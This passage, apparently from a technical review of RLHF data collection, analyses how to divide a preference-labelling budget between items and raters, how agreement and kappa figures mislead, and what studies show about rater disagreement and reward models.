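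An item with five valid grades always passes the spread test, because at least three of the five raters must favour the same response, and grades on the same side are never more than two apart. Even five random grades would pass, whereas three random grades would pass only 28% of the time. If the most disputed items get extra raters, as in HelpSteer2, the test is weakest on those items.

The spread test removed 10% of items from HelpSteer2-Preference. NVIDIA also excluded the 22% of remaining items whose scores averaged zero, because it considered low-confidence labels likely to be noise. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier found that low-confidence choices between summaries were less useful than confident ones but still better to include than to leave out. A weak preference can correctly reflect that two summaries are close in quality. They also found that removing raters with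 poor agreement did not help.

Filtering out raters can also change the majority label. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets and removed the raters whose answers were most inconsistent. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether the content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many answers from raters are not settled preferences, which would justify some filtering. But with this many verdicts reversed, choosing a filter also means choosing whose judgement counts.

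Community Alignment collected repeated judgements to study how preferences differ. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. It also used responses generated to differ from each other, because a model's usual responses are so similar that raters have little chance to express different preferences.

### The same number of judgements in both designs

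The table compares three ways to spend a hypothetical budget of 30,000 judgements: simple one-rater comparisons, InstructGPT's rankings and NVIDIA's method. It uses the average of 3.41 raters from HelpSteer2 and the 10% and 22% losses from HelpSteer2-Preference.

| Illustrative design | Judgements | Prompts | Responses read | Pairs for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater compares two responses | 30,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
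| One rater ranks four responses | 30,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| One rater ranks four, same total reading | 15,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Three to five raters compare two, then filtering | 30,000 | 8,800 | 60,000 | 6,200 |

The third row is the fairest comparison with NVIDIA's method if the vendor charges for time, though ranking four responses takes longer than just reading them. For the same amount of reading, ranking covers 1.7 times as many prompts and produces about 15 times as many pairs. Those pairs overlap, so they are less useful than the same number of independent pairs.

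NVIDIA's method can also cost more than the table shows. If the vendor and developer exclude half of all judgements, as they did for HelpSteer2, 30,000 judgements leave about 5,000 finished items, before any items that average zero are removed. Who pays for the excluded work depends on the contract. A vendor that promises three accepted judgements per item has to include the discarded ones in its price.

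When several raters label the same item, the developer learns which items are disputed and which raters are unreliable, and one careless person is less likely to determine a label. Ranking doesn't offer this protection, but it lets a rater compare a response with several others, and the broader range of prompts gives the reward model more situations to learn from. With either design, the developer would have missed the raters' shared preference for copied summaries in 2019.

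NVIDIA's own tests support its method but do not isolate the effect of extra raters. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same Llama 3 model on different datasets and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The model trained on HelpSteer2 got 88.8%, compared with 73.9% for Anthropic's much larger dataset and 66.1% for the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per response. But HelpSteer2 also had different prompts, clearer instructions and responses from stronger models, and Anthropic's data contained choices instead of detailed scores.

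### Why agreement rates are hard to compare

Agreement depends heavily on the difficulty of the items. In OpenAI's summarisation project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, where both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. A vendor could therefore report a higher rate by choosing easier items or letting raters confer, without finding better raters.

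The number of options matters too, as it did for OpenAI's summaries. Simple kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between OpenAI's researchers rose from 61% with four options in 2019 to 73% with two in 2020. If all options are equally popular, the kappas, which correct for chance agreement, are 0.48 and 0.46, so the apparent improvement disappears. On the same assumption, InstructGPT's 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of 0.45 and Anthropic's 63% to 0.26. NVIDIA's weighted kappas are still not directly comparable with these figures because they also account for the strength of each preference.

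Papers also treat ties differently. When Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement between raters and researchers, they left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent. That removes many close comparisons and should raise the agreement rate. Anthropic's 63% looks worse given that its dataset already excluded the weakest preferences.

Agreement rates also depend on whose judgments are compared. Anthropic compared raters with researchers, while OpenAI's 72.6% for InstructGPT compares raters with each other. OpenAI had selected those raters partly for their agreement with researchers. It also hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test, and its members agreed with each other more often, 77.3% of the time. High agreement within a group therefore doesn't show that a buyer selected its raters well.

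Filtering before measurement has the largest effect on reported agreement. The raw grades in HelpSteer2-Preference had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest grades and dropping items with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and removing items that averaged zero raised it to 0.878, without any rater changing an answer. NVIDIA attributes the kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference to strict recruitment and quality control as well as filtering, but it measured that figure after filtering too. The 0.890 therefore describes the consistency of the finished dataset and should not be compared with the 72% that OpenAI reported for unfiltered work.

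### Evidence of differences between vendors

Meta warns in its Llama 2 paper that different platforms and vendors can lead to "markedly different downstream model performance". The warning is about example answers that people wrote for the model to imitate, and Meta names no vendors and gives no figures. It supports checking purchased data in general, but it is not evidence about preference comparisons.

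For HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI supplied raters for the general, science and code items, and Translated supplied them for the multilingual items. Scale AI's raters mostly called one response "better", while Translated's raters gave more hedged answers, so their averages clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its raters to make stronger judgements, and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between responses. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of older ChatGPT conversations that had also supplied most prompts for HelpSteer2.

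Neither the vendor nor the source of the prompts explains all of NVIDIA's data. Scale AI's raters also judged HelpSteer2-Preference, where the averages clustered around zero as they did in Translated's work. The code prompts in HelpSteer3-Preference also came from ShareGPT, but raters gave strong judgements on them. Scale AI may have changed its rater training between the projects, or the mix of models and tasks may matter more than either the vendor or the source of the prompts.

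Slight preferences in opposite directions average to zero, and NVIDIA does not train on those items. If two vendors charge the same price per judgement, the one whose raters hedge more often with slight preferences will deliver fewer usable pairs, whatever the cause of the hedging.

### Most purchases never appear in a paper

Published datasets are a selected sample of what developers collect. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites research finding that major developers virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. NVIDIA was unusually open, but it first released HelpSteer2 with only average scores and added the individual judgements later. It also initially withheld the preference grades because it lacked the resources to run experiments showing their value. Other companies may never publish data that they have not shown to be useful.

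Repeated judgements are probably more common in the detailed papers than in commercial work. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two independent judgements per item and found that many public datasets did not have them. For one of its four datasets, it used several reward models in place of human raters. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, a public dataset with four human judgements per item, but trained on only one of the four, chosen at random, to imitate how developers typically collect preference data.

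## Theory of dividing a budget between items and raters

OpenAI usually bought one judgement per item and NVIDIA bought three to five. Either can be the better use of money, depending on how often raters make mistakes and how much a new item costs. In the simplest model of this choice, every item has one better response, and each rater picks it with probability q, independently of the other raters.

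### From agreement to accuracy

Buyers can't observe q directly without knowing the right answers, but they can observe how often two raters agree. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = q² + (1 − q)²

This rearranges to (2q − 1)² = 2 × agreement rate − 1. For an agreement rate of 73%, like that of OpenAI's researchers in 2020, the right-hand side is 0.46. Its square root is 0.68, so q is about 0.84. Agreement alone can't rule out the equation's other solution, q = 0.16, because raters who are usually wrong agree as often as raters who are usually right.

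A majority of three is right when all three raters are right or exactly two are:

majority accuracy = q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

If raters err independently and each is correct with probability q = 0.84, the majority vote of three is correct with probability 0.593 + 0.339, or about 0.93. Two extra judgements therefore cut the error rate from 16% to 7%. Adding two more raters costs the same again but raises accuracy only to about 97%. Sheng and colleagues give the formula for any odd number of raters.

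All of the improvement comes from items on which the three raters agree. In this model they agree on 60% of items and are right on 99% of those. On the other 40% they split two to one, and the majority is right only 84% of the time, because two opposing judgements cancel out and leave the equivalent of a single judgement.

### When three judgements are worth the money

To compare a large dataset of single judgements with a smaller one of majority votes, a developer needs a measure that combines size and accuracy. A simple one is

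information = n(2q − 1)²

where n is the number of items. The term 2q − 1 is the margin by which right labels outnumber wrong ones, here 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. Random errors partly cancel out over many items, so the margin stands out from the noise in proportion to √n, and squaring the product gives the formula. For items with three raters, majority accuracy replaces q.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give this measure some theoretical support. They proved that the error of a noise-corrected version of DPO is at most of the order of √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is the share of flipped labels, or 1 − q. Two datasets with the same n(2q − 1)² therefore have the same bound. But the measure is a heuristic, because the proof assumes a simplified model and random flips at a known rate, and it gives only an upper bound on the error.

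At q = 0.84, an item with one judgement is worth 0.46 and an item with three is worth 0.74. That is 1.6 times the information for three times the judgements, so single judgements are the better use of the budget if items cost nothing to prepare. The same holds for any q above one half, since a majority of three never carries more than 2.25 times the information of one judgement. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a similar result for evaluation in *Don't Label Twice*. Labelling more examples once is a better way to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate than taking majority votes on fewer examples.

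Preparation costs can reverse the result. If preparing an item costs g and a judgement costs c, the two designs break even when

0.462 / (g + c) = 0.744 / (g + 3c)

which gives g of about 2.3c. The table applies this to the earlier budget of $500,000 at $5 per judgement.

| Preparation cost per item | Items with one judgement | Information | Items with three judgements | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
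| $0 | 100,000 | 46,200 | 33,333 | 24,800 |
| $5.00 | 50,000 | 23,100 | 25,000 | 18,600 |
| $11.40 | 30,488 | 14,100 | 18,939 | 14,100 |
| $15.00 | 25,000 | 11,600 | 16,667 | 12,400 |

Generating two short chat responses should cost far less than $11.40, but an expert-written prompt could cost more. The break-even point also depends on how often raters agree. It falls to 1.4 judgements at 65% agreement and rises to 5.2 at 85%, because a majority vote corrects fewer errors when raters are accurate.

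A buyer can get the same majority label more cheaply by asking for a third judgement only when the first two differ. This takes an average of 2.27 judgements per item instead of three and lowers the break-even point from 2.3 judgements to about 1.1. However, the disputed items need a second round of work, which may be too slow for on-policy data.

The figure of 2.3 also depends on the choice of measure. With a measure from information theory, the number of bits a label reveals about the right answer, the break-even point is about 1.7. Both measures ignore how much the model has already learned. They grow in proportion to the budget, so the best design by either measure is the same for $5,000 as for $5 million. Sheng and colleagues point out that new examples help less once a model's learning curve has flattened. In some of their simulations, repeating labels then worked better than adding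 new examples, even though the new examples were free. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) likewise found that the best mix of cheap and expensive labels changed with the size of the budget.

Developers can also spend more on preparation to make each judgement more informative. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analysed a common method that generates several responses to a prompt and pairs the best one with another from the same set. More candidates make the difference within a pair larger and easier to learn from, but the dataset contains fewer comparisons between middling responses. They recommend more candidates when labels are scarce and fewer when generating responses is the bottleneck. Their analysis assumes that someone can identify the best candidate, which would require a human rater to read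 all of them.

### The case for labelling once

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) found in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* that one label per item is preferable when raters are right at least 82.5% of the time, assuming that items are free and the total number of labels is fixed. In the simple model, that accuracy corresponds to an agreement rate of 71%, so a project with 73% agreement is only slightly above the threshold.

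The result applies to a particular training method:

1. Train a model on the labels as they are.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often that rater's labels match the model's predictions.
3. Retrain the model, giving more weight to labels from raters who appear reliable.

The model takes the place of a second rater. Older methods estimate accuracy by comparing raters with each other, which is impossible when each item has only one label.

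The threshold comes from a limit on how much worse the trained model can be than the best available one. For N labels in total and r labels per item, the limit is proportional to

√r / (I × √N)

The information in one item's labels, I, equals (2q − 1)² for one label. For three labels, it is slightly higher than in the majority-vote calculation because the method distinguishes unanimous items from split ones. At q = 0.84, √r / I is 2.16 for one label and 2.26 for three, so one label is better by about 4%. At q = 0.80, the values are 2.78 and 2.62, so three labels are better.

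The simpler measure has no such threshold because it penalises errors less. As raters get worse, the number of single labels needed for the same guarantee grows as 1/(2q − 1)² under Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, but as 1/(2q − 1)⁴ under Khetan and colleagues' bound. Both are worst-case limits, so the threshold does not prove that repeated labels are better below 82.5%. In Khetan and colleagues' experiments, labelling each item once was still best with much less accurate raters.

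The proof also assumes that there are two possible answers, equally common overall. A developer can make them equally common in preference data by showing the two responses in random order. The 82.5% figure assumes that all raters are equally accurate on every item. The best available model must err on no more than a quarter of items, and there must be enough labels to judge each rater. With 40 raters and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.8 million labels, more than the 1.4 million comparisons behind Llama 2. Such theoretical requirements are usually far larger than a method needs in practice, but the guarantee doesn't formally cover most preference datasets.

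### Finding out which raters to trust

Real raters differ in accuracy, and averages can hide this. Suppose 68% of raters are always right and the other 32% guess. Two raters would still agree 73% of the time, and a randomly chosen judgement would still be right 84% of the time. But a buyer who could identify the guessers would have perfect labels from everyone else.

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied how cheaply a buyer can exploit such differences. They define a crowd's quality as the average of (2p − 1)² over its raters, where p is a rater's accuracy. Quality is 0.46 if every rater is right 84% of the time and 0.68 for the mixture of perfect raters and guessers.

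Their algorithm alternates between estimating the right answers, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and re-estimating each rater's reliability from how well that person's other judgements match those answers. To reach a given error rate, it needs a number of judgements per item proportional to 1/quality. Majority voting can need a number proportional to 1/quality², because it counts a guess as much as a careful answer. If the quality of the crowd halves, the cost doubles with the algorithm but can quadruple with majority voting.

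These results describe how costs grow, but they are not useful for deciding how many raters to hire. For a crowd quality of 0.46 and an error rate of 7%, the guarantee requires more than 230 judgements per item, although three are enough in the simple model.

The algorithm also needs raters to overlap. Karger and colleagues found that it beats majority voting only when

(raters per item − 1) × (items per rater − 1) × quality² > 1

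With three raters per item and a quality of 0.46, each person has to judge at least four items, which any paid rater would do. With one rater per item, the left-hand side is zero however many items each person judges, so the condition can't be met. The method of Khetan and colleagues handles this case by using the model's predictions.

Collecting several judgements per item is less useful once a buyer knows which raters are accurate. Sheng and colleagues worked out when a majority vote of three raters is more accurate than the best of the three alone. For raters with accuracies of 74%, 84% and 94%, their formula gives a majority accuracy of 93.8%, so a single judgement from the best rater would be slightly more accurate.

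Karger and colleagues assumed that buyers could not pick their raters, because workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were anonymous and might never return. In that case, choosing each new task based on earlier answers saves at most a constant factor in the worst case. Vendors' trained raters stay longer, so a developer can route more work to the good ones. Screening tests help find them, but the tests add to the cost and, as Karger and colleagues note, don't guarantee that people will keep trying after they pass.

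This research also has a different goal from a developer's. Karger and colleagues wanted the right answer to every item. A reward model can learn a correct general pattern from a dataset with many wrong labels if the errors are random, so a developer has less reason to pay for certainty about each label.

### Spreading judgements over many people

The models so far treat disagreement as error. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) consider people who disagree because they want different things. If 51% of users prefer one response and 49% prefer the other, a model that always gives the first disappoints almost half of them, however careful the labelling.

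Barreto and colleagues asked how far a reward model's average loss on a dataset can be from its average loss across the whole population of users. If m raters each judge k items, the main part of their bound is proportional to

√((W/k + V) / m)

W is the variation in loss from item to item for the same person, and V is the variation in average loss between people. More judgements per rater reduce only the error that comes from W. With 40 raters, the error from V remains even if each judges a million items, because the developer knows the tastes of only 40 people.

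For a fixed total of m × k judgements, the bound is lowest when k = 1, so that each judgement comes from a new person drawn from the population. Suppose W is four times V and the developer buys 100,000 judgements. With 40 raters, the main part of the bound is about five times as large as with 1,000 raters, and about 22 times as large as with 100,000 raters who each judge one item.

This result concerns the number of items per rater, not redundancy, which is the number of judgements per item. Barreto and colleagues give each rater a new set of items, so a dataset can have thousands of raters and still only one judgement per item. The raters also have to be a random sample of the users whose preferences matter. Hiring more people from an unrepresentative pool gives a more precise estimate of that pool's preferences, not those of the users.

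Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that hiring many raters for a few items each may not be feasible. Their bound counts judgements but leaves out the cost of recruiting, testing and training a rater. If that costs f per person, a standard calculation from survey sampling gives the best number of judgements per rater as

k = √((f/c) × (W/V))

If training a rater costs $150, each judgement costs $5, and W is four times V, the best k is about 11 judgements per rater. A budget of $500,000 then pays for roughly 2,400 raters. Asking each rater for only one judgement would spend nearly the whole budget on training and make the main part of the bound about 1.7 times as large. If tastes differ less, so that W is 400 times V, the best k rises to about 110.

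Actual projects often concentrate the work among far fewer raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used a small team that averaged roughly 4,000 annotations per person. A small team makes sense if the task has right answers that take training to recognise, but it is a poor way to learn what a varied public wants.

Estimating a rater's accuracy takes many judgements from that person, while estimating the range of tastes takes many people, so the two aims conflict when the budget is fixed. The methods that detect bad raters also can't distinguish a careless person from one with unusual preferences, since both disagree with everyone else. A developer has to decide which kind of disagreement matters more for a given set of prompts before using the theory to choose a design.

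### Where the assumptions fail

Calculating accuracy from agreement requires that raters make independent errors and that items be equally difficult. Sheng and colleagues list both assumptions among the limitations of their analysis. The table shows three hypothetical situations that all produce 73% agreement.

| Situation | One judgement is right | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| Raters make independent errors at the same rate on every item | 84% | 93% |
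| All raters make the same mistake on 10% of items | 73% | 82% |
| Raters guess on half of the items and almost always agree on the rest | 74% | 75% |

When raters share a mistake, like the preference for copied summaries in OpenAI's 2019 project, labeling more items reinforces it. The method of Khetan and colleagues could make it worse, because a model that had learned the raters' shortcut would classify raters who didn't use it as unreliable.

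When items vary in difficulty, extra judgements of the same item are mostly wasted. In the last row of the table, one rater is enough for the easy items, and three guesses are no better than one on the hard ones. Using three raters per item would be worth the money only if preparing an item cost more than 23 times as much as a judgement, compared with 2.3 times in the simple model. A developer could find out which situation applies by having several raters judge a small sample of items and checking whether the disagreements cluster on a few of them.

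The assumption of a single right answer causes a different problem. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between two responses depends on how often raters choose each one, so the minority's choices carry information. If the true gap is 1, a single rater prefers the better response about 73% of the time, but a majority of three raters prefers it about 82% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority labels learns a gap of 1.53 instead of 1. It still ranks the responses correctly, but it exaggerates how strongly people prefer one to the other.

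Keeping all three judgements avoids this distortion. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) shows that a model that correctly represents how people choose can learn faster from separate labels than from aggregated ones, and give more accurate probabilities. Aggregated labels are less efficient, but more robust when the model represents those choices incorrectly.

The value of a close comparison also depends on the model. An item that splits raters evenly is mostly noise if every item has a right answer, but under Bradley-Terry it is the most informative kind of comparison, because its result is hardest to predict. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) uses this idea to choose which pairs to compare next. In a simulation that ranked 100 alternatives, its method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average,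 while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. However, all 100 alternatives were comparable with each other, whereas a preference dataset usually has only a few responses to each prompt. The method also must analyse each round of answers before choosing the next pairs, so a developer would need a vendor that returns judgements quickly.

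## Experiments on repeated labels and disagreement

According to the simple theory, collecting one judgement per item is best if items cost nothing to prepare, even when raters are often wrong. Researchers have tested this by allocating the same number of labels in different ways. Most of their experiments used simpler tasks than comparing two chatbot responses.

### One budget, spent two ways

In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) gave each method a budget of 12,000 labels. One method used one label for each of 12,000 items. Another used three labels for each of 4,000 items and took a majority vote. They drew the labels at random from datasets that already had several per item, rather than hiring raters. The four tasks were spotting offensive language, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, classifying the sentiment of a text, and finding the answer to a question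 in a news article.

They trained up to three models on each task, the largest with 750 million parameters. Single labels beat majority votes in all 11 combinations of task and model. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Task | 12,000 items, one label each | 4,000 items, three labels each | 10,000 items, 1,000 of them relabelled | 12,000 items, reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
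| Sentence inference | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

The last column gives results using the best available label for every item, often a majority of three or five, regardless of budget. Comparing it with the first column shows that wrong labels lowered results by 0.5 to 1.5 points, which on every task was less than the loss from cutting the number of items to a third. Some of these gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, especially in question answering, but they are all in the same direction.

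The experiment supports the theory in the case where items are free. The texts already existed, so the only cost of adding an item was labeling it. The experiment doesn't test the case where an expert has to write each prompt.

The fourth column of the table shows a compromise. Chen and colleagues labelled 10,000 items once and trained a model on them. They then bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 items with the largest loss, where the model had given the recorded label a low probability. This used the same total of 12,000 labels and matched or slightly beat single labelling on every task. On the sentiment task, about 57% of the selected items had a wrong label. When they picked the 1,000 items at random instead, a mid-sized model did worse than with single labels on all four tasks.

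In preference data, a large loss could come from a careless rater or from one with unusual tastes. The same ambiguity affects methods for detecting bad raters.

### When repeated labels help

In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) found cases in which repeating labels was better. Their first task was to predict which of two poker hands was more likely to win after three of the five shared cards had been dealt. To label an item, they drew the last two cards at random and recorded the winner. In one example, a queen and a jack had a 67% chance of beating a pair of sevens, so a single draw would give the wrong label about a third of the time. Preference labels under the Bradley-Terry model are similarly random, and they conflict more often when the two options are close.

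Networks trained on single draws improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower accuracy. A moderate number of draws per item gave the best final result, and too many made training very inefficient. The theory's simple measures can't explain this pattern, but it fits Sheng and colleagues' warning about flattening learning curves.

Bertram and colleagues then used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and made a chosen share of the labels wrong. They tried between one and 99 labels per image. The best fixed number, judged mainly by the highest accuracy reached, was five when 20% or 40% of the labels were wrong, 11 at 60% and 15 at 80%. At 80%, networks trained on one or three labels per image did no better than guessing.

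These numbers shouldn't guide a purchase of preference data. At 20% noise, a network with three labels per image needed 5.45 million labels to reach 99% accuracy, while one with single labels needed 28.35 million. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so the second network went through all of them more than 470 times, with a newly drawn label each time. Nearly all of those labels were for images it had already seen, so the comparison is mostly between voting on repeated labels and learning from them one at a time.

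Voting is also unusually effective with ten possible answers. Wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine digits, so two labels for the same image rarely made the same mistake. At 20% noise, the chance that two labels are both wrong and match is about 0.4%, compared with 4% when there are only two responses to choose from.

### Evaluation can need more raters than training

Errors on different items partly cancel out during training. Evaluation may need a precise measurement of each item, particularly if it tests whether a model reflects the range of human opinion.

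In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide an evaluation budget between more items and more raters per item so that another team repeating the test would reach the same conclusion. They built a simulator from real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and job-related tweets. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from one to 500. For each combination, they checked how reliably a statistical test detected a built-in difference between two models.

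The best way to divide the budget between items and raters depended on the measure, according to two members of the team (Korn and Welty, 2026, *Building better AI benchmarks*). If the test counts how often a model matches the majority answer, adding items helps more than adding raters, which agrees with Dorner and Hardt's result for comparing classifiers. If the test measures the full range of answers, it is better to add raters, and often more than ten per item are needed. With the right division, about 1,000 judgements can be enough. An earlier study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make the best use of a fixed budget.

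Three raters per item give little information about the spread of opinion. If 70% of people prefer one response and 30% the other, three randomly chosen raters will all agree 37% of the time, which makes the item look undisputed. Ten raters will all agree only about 3% of the time.

A developer can use both designs. Out of 100,000 judgements, it could use 1,000 for a test set of 100 items with ten raters each, and the other 99,000 for training items with one rater each. The right size for the test set is uncertain because Google's simulations used ratings of single texts, not comparisons of two responses.

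### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, checked the simple theory's assumption that a dissenting judgement is a mistake by reading items on which raters had disagreed. They used the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and a version of HelpSteer2 that included the disputed items NVIDIA had filtered out. They ignored cases in which nobody had more than a slight preference. Raters still favoured different responses on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one rater who considered it significantly better.

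Response length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. A disagreement could have several causes. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting contributed to 20% of disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, and unclear prompts to 20% and 22%. For instance, a prompt to pretend to be a database server could be read as a request for a description of the server or for an imitation of its command line. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%.

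Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than raters' mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the items without asking the raters. A rater might choose the longer answer for its detail, or because time is short and it looks thorough at a glance. Either way, the disagreement would be classified as one about length. When three of the researchers classified the same items independently, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of about 0.6.

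Disagreement also depends on the format of the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge 720 items from Anthropic's dataset in two formats. In one, the students rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response or said that neither was better. Each item had the same two judges in both formats.

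Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. Yet when Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the ratings into preferences, a student's answers in the two formats matched only 60% of the time. Two different students comparing the same responses agreed 59% of the time. The sets of strongly disputed items in the two formats overlapped by only about 25%, compared with the 11% or so expected if the sets were unrelated.

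Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every setting. Two raters per item are too few to establish that, because one careless answer can make a clear item look disputed in one format but not the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev also gave raters deliberately general instructions that did not define quality. Still, a developer that discards disputed items would have discarded largely different ones after changing the format.

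Preferences can also depend on whether annotators read or hear the responses. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had one group read pairs of responses to 100 prompts while another group listened to the same words. About nine people in each group rated each response from 1 to 100. The groups' average ratings favoured the same response on only 53 of the prompts. The groups agreed more often when the difference in ratings was large, so many of the reversals were between responses with similar ratings.

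Some prompts have more than one good response. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark responses as acceptable or unacceptable instead of choosing the best one. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. A rule that keeps only the most widely accepted response would discard the other acceptable ones.

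The 79% figure is weaker evidence of a hidden consensus than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. Participants' written reasons are stronger evidence. On the use of Malay in a private company, for example, a majority accepted both practical workplace advice and a response about national identity. Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of cases, which a forced choice would have hidden.

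### What reward models do with contested items

In theory, a reward model trained on every judgement should learn how raters split. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley-Terry reward models on either each item's majority label or all the individual judgements.

On MultiPref items with high agreement, the model trained on majority labels gave the preferred response an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for the model trained on all judgements. Majority labels made the model more confident, as the theory predicts. But both models were about as confident on contested items as on items with high agreement, so they had learned which response people usually prefer without learning when people disagree.

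Zhang and colleagues measured how well a reward model's confidence identifies disagreement among annotators. Their score can be read as the probability of correctly guessing, from that confidence, which of two items had strong disagreement and which had high agreement, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels scored 0.46, and the one trained on all judgements scored 0.44. Training on all judgements therefore did not make confidence a useful guide to disagreement, even though in theory those judgements contain the information missing from majority labels.

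A Bradley-Terry score gap is a single number, so a gap of zero can mean either that people have no preference or that they have strong and opposite ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict a mean and a variance for each response's score. The difference between two scores then has a distribution, which the method divides into ranges. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference.

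If two responses have the same mean and the standard deviation of their difference is 0.2, the model predicts that 99% of raters will call them tied. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, it predicts 20% ties, 35% slight preferences and 45% significant preferences, with each kind of preference split equally between the two responses. A Bradley-Terry model would give each response a 50% chance of being preferred in both cases.

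This method raised the score for spotting disagreement to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. It predicted individual choices as accurately as the ordinary models did, at about 66% and 68%. A similar method that predicted the full range of HelpSteer2's five-point ratings reached 0.65 but was slightly less accurate at predicting choices. These improvements are modest, and a developer that used such a model to remove contested items would still miss many and remove some that weren't contested.

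AI judges, which developers use to evaluate models and to produce AI feedback, had the same problem. The one that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner on 74% of contested MultiPref pairs and 73% of pairs with high agreement. When raters disagreed about whether a model should have refused a request, the judge picked the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Replacing raters with such a judge would make compliance the usual outcome in these disputed cases, without anyone having chosen that policy.

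### What each way of handling disagreement costs

The table uses the simple model in which each rater is right 84% of the time. A developer buys three judgements on each of 1,000 items at $5 per judgement, or $15,000 in total.

| Rule | Training labels | Cost per label | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1,000 | $15 | The size of the minority |
| Discard items without unanimous agreement | About 600 | $25 | All items with a known disagreement |
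| Keep every judgement | 3,000 | $5 | Nothing from the data, but an ordinary reward model may not learn the disagreement |
| Predict a distribution | 1,000 sets of three | $15 per set | Which rater gave which answer |

Discarding comparisons on which raters disagree gives the cleanest labels, but the smaller dataset contains about a fifth less information than the majority labels, by the measure in the previous section. It also removes the close comparisons that would help a reward model learn fine distinctions. NVIDIA filtered HelpSteer2 less strictly, allowing small differences between raters.

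Discarding items that annotators disagree on also raises the reported agreement, as it did for NVIDIA. In the comparison format, Dsouza and Kovatchev raised the weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72 by removing the 13% of items with the largest disagreements. They then tried keeping those items and combining the answers from both formats, but that still gave no clear label.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, measured how such rules change a finished model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to gender-related prompts, with about three people per response. Participants rated each response's toxicity and four other qualities on five-point scales. They received about $6,000 in total, or $1.10 each time one of them rated a response.

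Ali and colleagues prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven language models on each version with DPO. Another AI model then scored the toxicity of their answers. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, and averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229. The reduction was 0.158 with majority vote, 0.146 with only the first person's rating, and 0.039 with only unanimous items.

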